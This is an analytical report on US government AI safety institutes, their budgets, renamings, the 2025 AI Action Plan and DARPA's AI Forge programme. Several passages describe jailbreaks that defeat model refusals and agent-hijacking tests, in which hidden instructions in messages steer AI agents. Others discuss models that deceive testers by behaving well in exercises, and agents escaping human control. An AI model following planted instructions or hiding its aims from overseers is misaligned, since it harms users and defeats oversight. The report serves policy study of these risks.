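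AISI and its British counterpart published their first joint results in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested whether the model could help with dangerous biological work, exploit software flaws, and do the work of a software or AI engineer. They also tested its safeguards. AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked.

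In December the two institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. Their tests included 40 public hacking exercises. In a typical exercise, testers hide a short string of text behind a software flaw, and the model has to find and exploit the flaw to retrieve the text, so success is easy to judge. The o1 model solved 45 percent of the exercises and the best comparison model solved 35 percent, a difference of four exercises. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

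A study that AISI published in January 2025, days before Biden left office, came closer to research on adversarial robustness. It examined agent hijacking, in which an AI agent, such as an email assistant, reads a message with hidden instructions and follows them. AISI ran an existing public test on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. AISI's testers then wrote new attacks, the best of which succeeded 81 percent of the time. The old test alone would therefore have understated the agent's vulnerability.

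Like most of what AISI published, these results made it harder for developers to overrate their defences but did not include a better defence. The institute planned to support research on safety methods, and both company agreements covered ways of reducing risk, but its main public products were tests, guidance on testing and the draft guidelines on misuse. With Christiano on its staff, AISI could have done alignment research itself, but it had few people, and the White House's deadlines kept them working on tests and guidance.

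The case for counting AISI as a funder of alignment research depends on what developers do with its test results. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the institute's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Public money made this system safer, but OpenAI did the repair, and its benefits may not extend to other companies' products.

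### A new name and a new mission in 2025

Kelly left in early February 2025, about two weeks after the revocation. Reuters reported that the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris would not include anyone from AISI. Later in February, news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees, whose probationary status gave them little protection. AISI was barely a year old, so its staff were unusually vulnerable. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people, but the threat gave staff with good industry offers a reason to leave.

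In March, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the research agreement for consortium members. The new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of them. NIST also asked members to prioritise reducing ideological bias, and it dropped language on tools for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The agreement governed what outside members contributed, so it did not stop NIST's own scientists from studying model behaviour. A university team working on deceptive models could probably still have contributed, but under the heading of security or testing rather than AI safety.

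Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. He said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits.

Under Biden, AISI's mission was to advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety across risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, among others. Lutnick kept much of the practical work, including signing voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for dangerous abilities and helping to write guidelines. He narrowed the risks to "demonstrable" ones, citing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and removed the references to public safety and rights. He also added duties related to competition between countries. CAISI would compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden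 backdoors in foreign systems, and oppose foreign rules that it considered a burden on American companies.

The word "demonstrable" is the most important change for alignment. Computer scientists can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code by running the code. In mid-2025 the evidence that a model might escape its developer's control came mostly from contrived experiments, and an official could reasonably have read Lutnick's statement as excluding that risk. That reading has since become harder to defend. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, refers to "mounting reports" of AI agents out of control.

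In its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI applied AISI's methods to its own new mission, hijacking agents much as AISI had in January. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. These robustness findings are serious and would help a company choose a model to build on. They gave developers less help with improving their models than the January study had, because the purpose was to compare suppliers.

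The Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI further testing work and made it a partner in the DARPA programme that became AI Forge.

### Ten million dollars, more or less

AISI had no dedicated funding for its first four months, and NIST paid for it from existing budgets. Congress first mentioned a sum for it in March 2024, in the explanatory statement for that year's spending law. The table shows what presidents have requested and what Congress has provided since then.

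| Fiscal year | Requested | Provided by Congress | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing for AISI, which did not exist at the time of the request | Up to $10 million for AISI | "Up to", in the explanatory statement |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, including AISI | No new sum | Full-year stopgap, with no explanatory statement |
| 2026 | $707.2 million for all of NIST's laboratory research | At least $55 million for NIST's AI work and up to $10 million for CAISI | "No less than" and "up to", in the explanatory statement |
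| 2027 | $28.0 million for CAISI | No full-year law by November 30, 2026 | Stopgap until December 11 |

Biden's request for 2025 was the first attempt to give the institute a budget to match its duties. Congress never voted on it separately. In March 2025, with Trump in office, Congress passed a stopgap for the rest of the fiscal year that did not include the extra $47.7 million Biden had requested.

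The explanatory statement for fiscal year 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's "ongoing" AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand this work through CAISI. NIST could have followed the statement's wording by spending $55 million on AI elsewhere in its laboratories and nothing on CAISI. According to Federal Budget IQ, every agency covered by the bill must follow the statement's directions. Under the principle GAO describes, that duty is legally binding only if it is in the act itself. Trump signed the act on January 23, 2026, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* in the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy.

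The $10 million ceiling is sometimes reported as an actual allocation. In April 2026, 26 organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and several AI safety groups, wrote to House appropriators to ask for more money for NIST. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), describes $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI. ABC News uses the same word and puts the amount at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Even if the exact figure is uncertain, CAISI clearly has far less money than the British institute, although the UK's AI industry is much smaller.

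In June 2026, a second edition of NIST's budget slides, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), put CAISI's starting point for the 2027 request at $11.0 million, slightly more than the "up to $10 million" in the explanatory statement. NIST may have counted pay rises or other money from its general research account. The slides do not break down CAISI's spending by activity, so they do not show how much of the $11.0 million went to research rather than testing.

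### A larger NIST with less money for its laboratories

NIST's total funding for 2026 looked generous because Congress raised it by 60 percent, from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million. The first edition of the slides *NIST Budget Update*, which Gates and Szakal (2026) presented in March, shows where the money went. Thomas Gates runs NIST's budget office, and Christopher Szakal runs its policy and planning.

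| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Local projects chosen by members of Congress | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| NIST total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Local projects account for $663.2 million (96 percent) of the $690.2 million increase in 2026. This money goes to outside recipients, such as universities in the home states of members of Congress, and NIST cannot use it to hire AI scientists. The rest of the increase comes from an extra $40.2 million for repairs and maintenance at NIST's own sites, partly offset by a $13.3 million cut to the laboratory budget, which CAISI and the rest of NIST's AI work depend on.

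The administration had asked for only $707.2 million for the laboratories, a much deeper cut than Congress made. In March, NIST planned to protect critical and emerging technologies, communications networks, cybersecurity and measurement services, and to spread the reduction over its other work. AI normally counts as a critical technology, so CAISI was probably protected from the cut.

For 2027, the administration again proposed a deep cut to NIST's laboratories, to $729.2 million, but this time it also asked to increase CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. To do both, NIST would have to cut the rest of its laboratory research by about $132 million, or 16 percent. The cuts might affect teams that CAISI relies on, such as NIST's measurement experts.

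The Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from the institute's name, thus made the largest request for the institute by name. According to Gates and Szakal, the extra $17.0 million would speed up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, and support America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". They also list work similar to that of Biden's AISI, including tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. CAISI would also analyse leading Chinese models and track AI progress. The slides mention "collaborative research" on securing commercial AI systems, which could include work on robustness, but they do not mention interpretability or control. The organisations that wrote to Congress in April asked for interpretability, alongside testing and security.

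The increase had not become law by the end of November 2026. House appropriators proposed $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the administration had requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats described this as $119 million below the 2026 level. The proposed amount is a lump sum for all the laboratories and does not determine CAISI's share. Senate Republican appropriators published their own proposal and summarised it in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

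Neither chamber's version was law. Trump signed a stopgap on September 2 that funds the government until December 11, and none of the twelve annual spending bills had become law by November 30, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that another stopgap seems inevitable and that the White House suggested one lasting until March 31. NIST could move some money to CAISI from elsewhere in its research account, but Congress has not yet provided the $17.0 million.

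### Voluntary testing and a vacant post in 2026

Trump gave pre-release testing a presidential mandate again on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government would first develop classified benchmarks that companies could use to measure their models' advanced cyber abilities. The results would identify "covered frontier models". Officials would then agree with developers on a voluntary framework giving the government early access to those models.

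The access could last up to 30 days before a developer shared the model with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It is meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use a similar model to exploit them.

Alignment is a marginal part of this scheme. A model qualifies for early access because it is good at hacking, so one with modest hacking skills and a strong tendency to deceive its users could fall outside the scheme. But testers might also find other problems in a covered model during the 30 days, if they look for them.

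CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes CAISI as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, though the White House's fact sheet does not name the center as the tester. When the order came out, CAISI was having difficulty keeping a director. In April the administration hired one and dismissed him within days, ABC News reported. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became CAISI's acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

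The center was renamed again after Trump's September order on "super intelligence", and by October 12 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026) connects the term to Trump's belief that the technology has a branding problem. Lutnick's 2025 renaming had removed "safety", and the new name puts "innovation" ahead of "standards".

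According to CNA, The Information reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move and wanted the center's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI.

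Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, by November, CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, so the details of the arrangement are uncertain. The AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August.

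Critics of the move fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Supporters think the center could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be right. A test result that reaches the president's science adviser within a day may do more to delay a dangerous release than a report published online. But outside researchers cannot check or build on a result they never see, and much of the value of AISI's work on agent hijacking came from publishing the method. Withholding results would hurt alignment research more than national security, because security agencies can act on secret findings.

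The silence also affects the voluntary system. In September, leading AI companies signed a safety pact with Trump based on what he called "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. Published tests would be one way. OpenAI, whose models CAISI would test, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### Bills to give the center a legal basis

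Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bill that would make the center permanent by writing it into law. The House Science Committee advanced it on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation bill like this one creates a body or programme and may recommend a budget, but it provides no money. Its main effect would be to stop a future secretary from closing the center or giving its work to someone else.

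In November, House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill from the summer, co-written by Obernolte, before the new Congress takes over on January 3, 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, says the bill would establish CAISI within the Commerce Department and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That is about nine times NIST's figure for CAISI's current budget and more than three times the administration's request. The duties Vedomosti lists are to develop and test rules for the safe use of AI and to monitor the industry, so legislators would have to add research on safety methods if they wanted the larger budget to pay for it.

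Time is short because bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, and Democrats will control both chambers in January. Their plans for AI are still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill she worked on with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

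Another proposal, the American AI Security Act, would make testing compulsory but give the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA) instead. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, but developers would have to give the NSA access to their models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. A company could generally release its model only after following the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

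Gottheimer argues that private testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Under his bill, testing would no longer depend on companies' goodwill, as it did under AISI's agreements. But the bill would also give the most consequential tests to an agency that keeps its findings secret, and the bill's list of dangers omits models that act against their users' intentions.

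## The AI Action Plan, July 2025

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. A same-day response from the think tank R Street, *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, describes a 23-page document with three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Wilson Center's 2026 audit of the plan's progress, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, counts 103 recommendations.

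Three of the plan's 103 recommended policy actions appear under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", after five sentences explaining why the country needs this research. Biden's order did not call for the research, so it gave no comparable explanation.

### The case for the research

The White House plan begins by acknowledging that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood," according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policy. The plan treats this lack of understanding as a problem for scientists to solve, whereas Biden's order had treated it as something for agencies to work around.

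The White House wrote that technologists understand large language models in general terms but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". Engineers choose a model's design, training data and training procedure, so they know enough to build another model like it, but not enough to tell an intelligence analyst why the model flagged one satellite image as suspicious and ignored a similar one. Alignment researchers need more than an explanation of one output. To learn whether a model has an unwanted goal, they would have to know what it would do in situations that have not come up yet.

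According to the third sentence, the lack of explanations "can make it hard to predict the behavior of any specific AI system". Most of the case for interpretability over ordinary testing depends on this claim, which is only partly right. People can predict a system they don't understand if future conditions resemble the tests, as with the hospital chatbot that gets about 90 percent of dosing questions right. Explaining one past answer also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of the next. Knowing the mechanism helps most in unfamiliar conditions, which are common in war and make test scores a poor guide. DARPA is funding both approaches, since its AIQ teams look for guarantees without examining a model's internals.

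The White House said it cared about prediction because unpredictable behaviour makes advanced AI harder to rely on in military and security work, and in other settings "where lives are at stake". That wording would cover hospitals and railways, but the fifth and last sentence promises only that breakthroughs will help the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

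The harm in this argument is that officials leave a capable system unused or underused. Later events gave the premise some support. According to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system in June 2026, after the company's partners reported jailbreaks that undermined its controls. Weak robustness limited who could use a powerful model, although the administration responded with an export control.

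Biden's order listed the risk that a model might evade human control. The Action Plan's section on the national security risks of frontier models covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and new security vulnerabilities. It mentions "malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' AI systems, which CAISI was to check for backdoors. Apart from the word "control" in the research passage, none of the recommendations clearly covers an American model that acts against its developer's wishes.

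The motive for the research affects when officials consider the job done, even though the science is much the same either way. A method that reveals why a military planning model chose a supply route might also reveal that a commercial model is concealing something. But if the purpose is adoption, officials can stop funding the research once officers trust the system, and officers may well trust a system that has behaved well in every exercise. Researchers looking for deception would treat that record as weak evidence, because a deceptive model would behave well in exercises too.

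### Three recommendations and no budget

The most specific of the three recommendations is a "technology development program" on interpretability, control systems and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF as partners. It became AI Forge. The term "technology development" fits awkwardly with the "fundamental breakthroughs" in the plan's preceding sentence. Technology development normally means turning known science into something usable, but nobody yet has a reliable science of what goes on inside a large model. NSF's involvement reduces the mismatch, because its main business is basic research.

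The White House also recommended that OSTP prioritize "fundamental advancements" in the same fields in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which sets federal goals for AI research. The recommendation has no effect until OSTP writes that Strategic Plan.

The remaining recommendation was a hackathon, a short competition in which teams build or break software. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, NSF and unnamed academic partners were to coordinate it. Academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". In work on nuclear weapons, "use control" means preventing unauthorised people from setting a weapon off. If the White House meant something similar, the testers would check who can operate a system, not whether it follows its operator's intent. Either way, the hackathon would evaluate systems. Teams can find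 a way around a chatbot's safeguards in a weekend, but they can rarely work out how the model represents those safeguards in that time.

The plan does not define interpretability, control or robustness. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing, briefly defines interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as ensuring that they "remain in human control", and robustness as withstanding attacks from "adversaries such as China". This definition of control is closer to the danger described in Biden's order than to DARPA's idea of systems that carry out human intent. A factory robot with a working off switch, for example, remains in human control even if it has misunderstood its instructions.

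The passage gives no dollar amount or deadline, and the White House neither requested nor announced new funding for it. DARPA and NSF would have to pay for the work from existing budgets or ask Congress for more. The plan's three pillars also contain no dollar figures.

Agencies that wanted to fund a recommendation in the plan could find the money even when the plan named no sum. The White House also urged agencies, again without a sum, to invest in automated laboratories that scientists can run remotely. According to the House Science Committee, NSF responded with a funding opportunity of up to $100 million. By August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, NSF had announced a $400 million national network of such laboratories, including $380 million of its own investment.

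### The provisions around the passage

Evaluation has its own section directly after the research passage, with five recommendations. They include guidelines to help agencies test their own AI systems, testbeds run through the Energy Department and NSF, and meetings on evaluation that CAISI must convene at least twice a year, one of the plan's few measurable commitments. The national security section contains four more recommendations on evaluation and the staff to carry it out. By number of recommendations, the White House gave testing far more attention than research on interpretability and control. Biden had done the same, although he never gave that research its own heading.

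"Advance the Science of AI", the section directly before the research passage, has one recommendation. It asks agencies to prioritize research on "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI" and to reflect this in the same forthcoming R&D plan. The White House asked OSTP to prioritize both capabilities and interpretability in one plan, without guidance on which to favor if funding ran short. The two goals can also conflict because researchers have built most of their interpretability methods for the kinds of neural network in use today, and a new paradigm could force them to start again.

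Robustness appears in more parts of the plan than interpretability or control. In the section on secure design, the White House described promoting resilient and secure AI as "a core activity of the U.S. government" and asked the Director of National Intelligence to publish a standard on AI assurance. The section on critical infrastructure calls for systems that can warn their operators of data poisoning and other attacks. Neither section mentions interpretability. This emphasis fits the reason the White House gave for the research, since military users have more reason to expect failures from outside attacks than from any other cause.

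The plan's recommendations apply the word "alignment" to an AI model only once. Under a heading about free speech, the White House told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results as appropriate. Alignment in this sense is undesirable, but testing for it is related to alignment research, because testers have to find out which values a model expresses and whether those values change with the wording or language of a question. The same tests would work on American models, but the recommendation covers only Chinese ones.

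The White House proposed a purchasing rule for American models, under which the government would sign contracts only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump turned the proposal into an executive order the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to the House Science Committee, developers may comply by releasing certain information about a model, such as its evaluations. The rule therefore gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to test and document political neutrality, but no similar reason to make their models easier to interpret.

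The same free-speech section contains the instruction to remove misinformation and other topics from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Researchers can still study models that invent facts, and NIST can still cover invented facts as a failure of reliability. The change is likely to hurt researchers who cite the framework to explain why their work matters to the government, because they will have one less passage to cite.

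The plan's support for open-weight models may help interpretability research more than some of the provisions that mention interpretability. The White House described open models as "essential for academic research", because scientists often need a model's weights and training data. The House Science Committee reported that NSF would put $75 million and the chip company Nvidia $77 million into a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. NSF designated that money for scientific discovery, so it is not alignment funding. But fully open models would give interpretability researchers more models to study, including on the National Deep Inference Fabric, which can host only models with published weights.

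### Where the passage came from

The White House drew up the plan after a public consultation in early 2025, which drew more than 10,000 comments. According to R Street, the White House asked for the "priority policy actions needed to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", and for ways to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. It did not invite proposals on safety, so groups that wanted safety research had good reason to present it as a source of American strength.

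In comments submitted in March, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) warned that frontier models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or synthesise deadly pathogens within a few years, and that hostile governments would try harder to steal American technology. After the plan came out, MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* listed interpretability and control research among the ARI proposals that the White House had included.

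The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had campaigned for interpretability specifically. It wanted a shared repository of techniques, a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing, especially for high-stakes uses, and research agreements under which AI companies and interpretability groups would examine critical systems together. FAS welcomed the plan's research agenda because it echoed earlier proposals. The White House adopted the general idea of funding the field but not the purchasing preference. Its only new condition for buying language models was ideological neutrality.

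The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, came closest to the White House's reasoning. Its *Securing America's AI Future* (June 2025) called for federal funding of "high-risk, high-reward projects" on robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability. CNAS argued that the lack of interpretability creates operational risks and discourages government agencies from adopting AI. It estimated that American firms had invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times the Chinese figure, but expected companies to still neglect research with little commercial payoff.

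CNAS probably did not supply the passage. It sent its comments to a separate consultation on the R&D plan only a month before the White House published the Action Plan, when officials must already have written much of the text. The resemblance is better evidence that the argument was already common among Washington's national security experts. MacKenzie's claim has a similar weakness, because several groups had asked for the same research and an advocacy group has an interest in taking credit. The consultation does show that interpretability had supporters outside AI safety circles, with an argument that an administration committed to dominance could accept.

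### Approval and criticism

The research passage was among the better-received parts of the plan. Blockchain.News' *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Bolster U.S. Leadership* reported that Anthropic, which does interpretability research itself, commended the priority given to all three fields. The article also says the plan advocates public reports on safety testing, but the plan does not recommend that American developers publish such reports. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) criticised the plan for asking for little transparency from domestic developers.

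Joe O'Brien, also of IAPS, called the DARPA programme and the place in the R&D plan "great to see". He wanted the government to add topics that industry neglects, such as how AI agents interact with each other. This would address a real weakness, because leading AI companies already pay for interpretability research on their own models, and federal money will add more if it goes to questions that no single company has to answer.

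The passage's heading begins with the word "Invest", but its recommendations do not commit any agency to spend anything. Some supporters read more into the passage than that. In ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Brandie Nonnecke described a "call for major investment" in the three fields. Her criticisms were about other provisions, including one that would let the White House budget office restrict AI funding for states with burdensome regulations.

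Critics of the passage itself mostly objected to its scope. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, saw a gap in its coverage of the systems that individuals and businesses use, which also need to be safe, secure and interpretable. It proposed an independent assurance industry to check them. Better interpretability methods would help such an industry, but someone would have to require the checks or pay for them, and the White House had justified the research on national security grounds.

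An article in Insurance Journal (2025) accepted the plan's account of today's models but objected that the plan ignored how artificial general intelligence and superintelligence would make the problem worse. The TrojAI results give this objection some support, since analysing a model's weights for hidden flaws became less effective as models grew. If other methods also become less effective, research on current systems may not keep up with new ones. The White House could reply that research has to start with current systems because scientists cannot examine ones that do not yet exist.

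O'Brien and his colleague Oliver Guest raised the most serious criticism from the standpoint of alignment. They accepted that the United States has good security reasons to want dominance in AI, but argued that the focus on beating China downplays a danger to both countries, "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control". They wrote that Washington and Beijing might need to agree on shared limits, such as keeping models reasoning in human language so that people can read the steps that led to an answer. The plan does not propose any agreement of this kind, which would cost very little research money but would restrict how companies train their models.

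Jenny Marron of IAPS doubted that agencies could carry out the plan after cuts to their budgets and staff. She also noted that the three executive orders issued by then dealt only with the parts that promote and accelerate AI, and asked whether the security parts would get orders too. Trump signed an order on voluntary testing and a memorandum on national security AI in June 2026.

### What happened to the recommendations

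| Recommendation | Leader named | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA | Introduced in June 2026 as AI Forge |
| New National AI R&D Strategic Plan | OSTP | No sign of publication |
| Priority in that plan for interpretability, control and robustness | None | Depends on the plan |
| Priority in that plan for AI capabilities | None | Depends on the plan |
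| Hackathon for academics | None | No public record of it |
| Evaluations of Chinese models | CAISI | Several published |
| Revision of NIST's risk framework | NIST | Under way |

The Wilson Center judged that, by August 27, 2026, the administration had completed seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Another nine were in progress, and the center could not verify the remaining 33 from public information. It found that the administration did best on recommendations a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and less well on those that depended on construction, appropriations or sustained cooperation between agencies.

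CAISI's work on Chinese models fits this finding. By August 2026 it had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The Wilson Center could not establish how other agencies use these results.

### The missing research plan

The R&D plan does not fit the Wilson Center's pattern. Publishing it requires no construction, appropriation or agreement with a foreign government, and OSTP had begun work on it before the Action Plan came out.

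The plan it would replace dates from May 2023. A Boast AI blog post from that week described it as the first update since 2019 and emphasised its theme of "trustworthy AI". The fourth of the plan's nine strategies is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, which includes research on testing and verifying that systems work as they should and on protecting them from attack. The plan has no budget of its own, but its list of priorities gave agencies a reason to propose safety projects.

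In April 2025 the administration asked the public how to replace the 2023 National AI R&D Strategic Plan. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), a page run by the office that coordinates federal computing research, the new plan would cover three to five years, and its aims included economic and national security, human flourishing and continued American dominance. The administration also wanted the plan to focus on the federal government's "unique role" in AI research, and said it would consider comments already submitted for the Action Plan.

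The 2023 plan treated safety as a goal in itself. In the consultation, the strongest argument for including a safety project was that companies would not do the work themselves. Methods for certifying AI systems across a whole industry would easily meet this test, but work on making chatbots follow instructions might not, because companies have strong commercial reasons to do it. The Action Plan partly resolved this in July by promising to prioritize interpretability, control and robustness, regardless of what the private sector was doing.

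More than a year after the Action Plan called for a new R&D plan, OSTP does not appear to have published one. The House Science Committee's briefing in January 2026 cited only the April 2025 consultation. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, published on August 20, 2026, Stan (2026) wrote that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, which would settle where open-weight models stand in federal policy. Stan did not name the plan but probably meant the R&D plan, since the Action Plan calls for it in its section on open-weight AI. The Wilson Center's audit a week later does not mention the R&D plan.

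OSTP had the capacity to write strategies. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?* describes two documents from the summer of 2026: an OSTP report on reforming federal science, and a memo from OSTP and the White House budget office on research priorities for fiscal year 2028. In August, the White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which the CHIPS and Science Act required. It lists three priority areas for battlefield dominance: AI and autonomy, undersea technology, and space technology. It also refers agencies to the budget memo for research priorities.

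The delay affects funding because a national research plan is one way for a priority to reach agencies' budget requests. The administration wrote its 2026 and 2027 budget requests and its 2028 research priorities without a new plan. Officials can still put interpretability directly into a budget memo, and DARPA did not need the R&D plan to start AI Forge. The delay matters more for NSF and the Energy Department, which have many competing demands on their research money.

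The documents that OSTP did publish could also make university research on alignment harder to fund. According to the Atlantic Council, they call for lower overhead payments to universities and require grant recipients to share costs with a private funder or with state or local government. Alignment researchers may cope with this better than most, because AI safety already attracts philanthropic money and Open Philanthropy's 2023 gift to NSF was a similar arrangement, but they would depend more on the interests of a few donors and companies. For 2027 the administration again asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

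### The hackathon

No public record of the hackathon had appeared by late 2026. The House Science Committee did not mention it in its list of the plan's recommendations, nor did the Wilson Center in its audit. The Presidential AI Challenge, which opened for applications in August 2025, is a separate event that celebrates the achievements of students and teachers. It came out of an AI education order that Trump signed in April.

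The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that the hackathon has not taken place, since its purpose was to attract "the best and brightest" from American universities, which would be hard to do in secret. Agencies may still have held a small event without announcing it, because some of the systems they would want to test are classified.

The wording of the recommendation may be part of the reason. Five federal bodies were to coordinate with academic partners, but the White House did not name a leader among them, although it named one for the DARPA programme, so no official would have had to explain a failure to hold the event. CAISI, an obvious candidate to run it, had seventeen tasks under the plan by NIST's count and spent much of 2026 without a permanent director.

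## AI Forge, the research programme the plan called for

AI Forge is a programme to fund university research on AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness for national security. DARPA and NSF developed it with CAISI and announced it on June 1, 2026, ten months after the Action Plan recommended it. By late November 2026 the programme had a research agenda, an administrator and one completed round of applications, but no award had become public.

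### From the workshop to the first applications

To set the agenda, DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies in January 2026, and they agreed on the most important problems. DARPA has not named the companies, and it does not list university researchers among the participants, although universities are to do the work. DARPA turned the results into fifteen research challenges with guidance from NSF and CAISI, and after conversations with the Action Plan's authors, and published them on June 1.

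On the same day, DARPA asked universities to describe their expertise. Its request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave them three weeks to respond and allowed one response per university, approved by the vice president for research or an equivalent officer. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and presented them as confirmation of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. They are weaker evidence of demand than DARPA suggested, because a submission of up to eight pages took a university little work and DARPA was using the responses to compile its list of interested institutions.

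DARPA promised that a nonprofit would administer the programme's forum, through which universities, companies and agencies are to choose and manage projects. GovSignals, which operates the forum's online platform, names Riverside Research as the administrator in *About AI Forge*. Govly's *Specialized Engineering Support Delivery Order Awarded to Riverside Research Institute* confirms that Riverside is a nonprofit and describes its field as science and engineering for defence and national security. Riverside Research (2024) announced a five-year contract worth an estimated $160 million with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

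A team applies with an abstract of up to five pages on one challenge, and each university may submit one abstract per cycle. The forum's Governing Council picks teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day, then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. After 12 months, each winning team demonstrates its results to the council.

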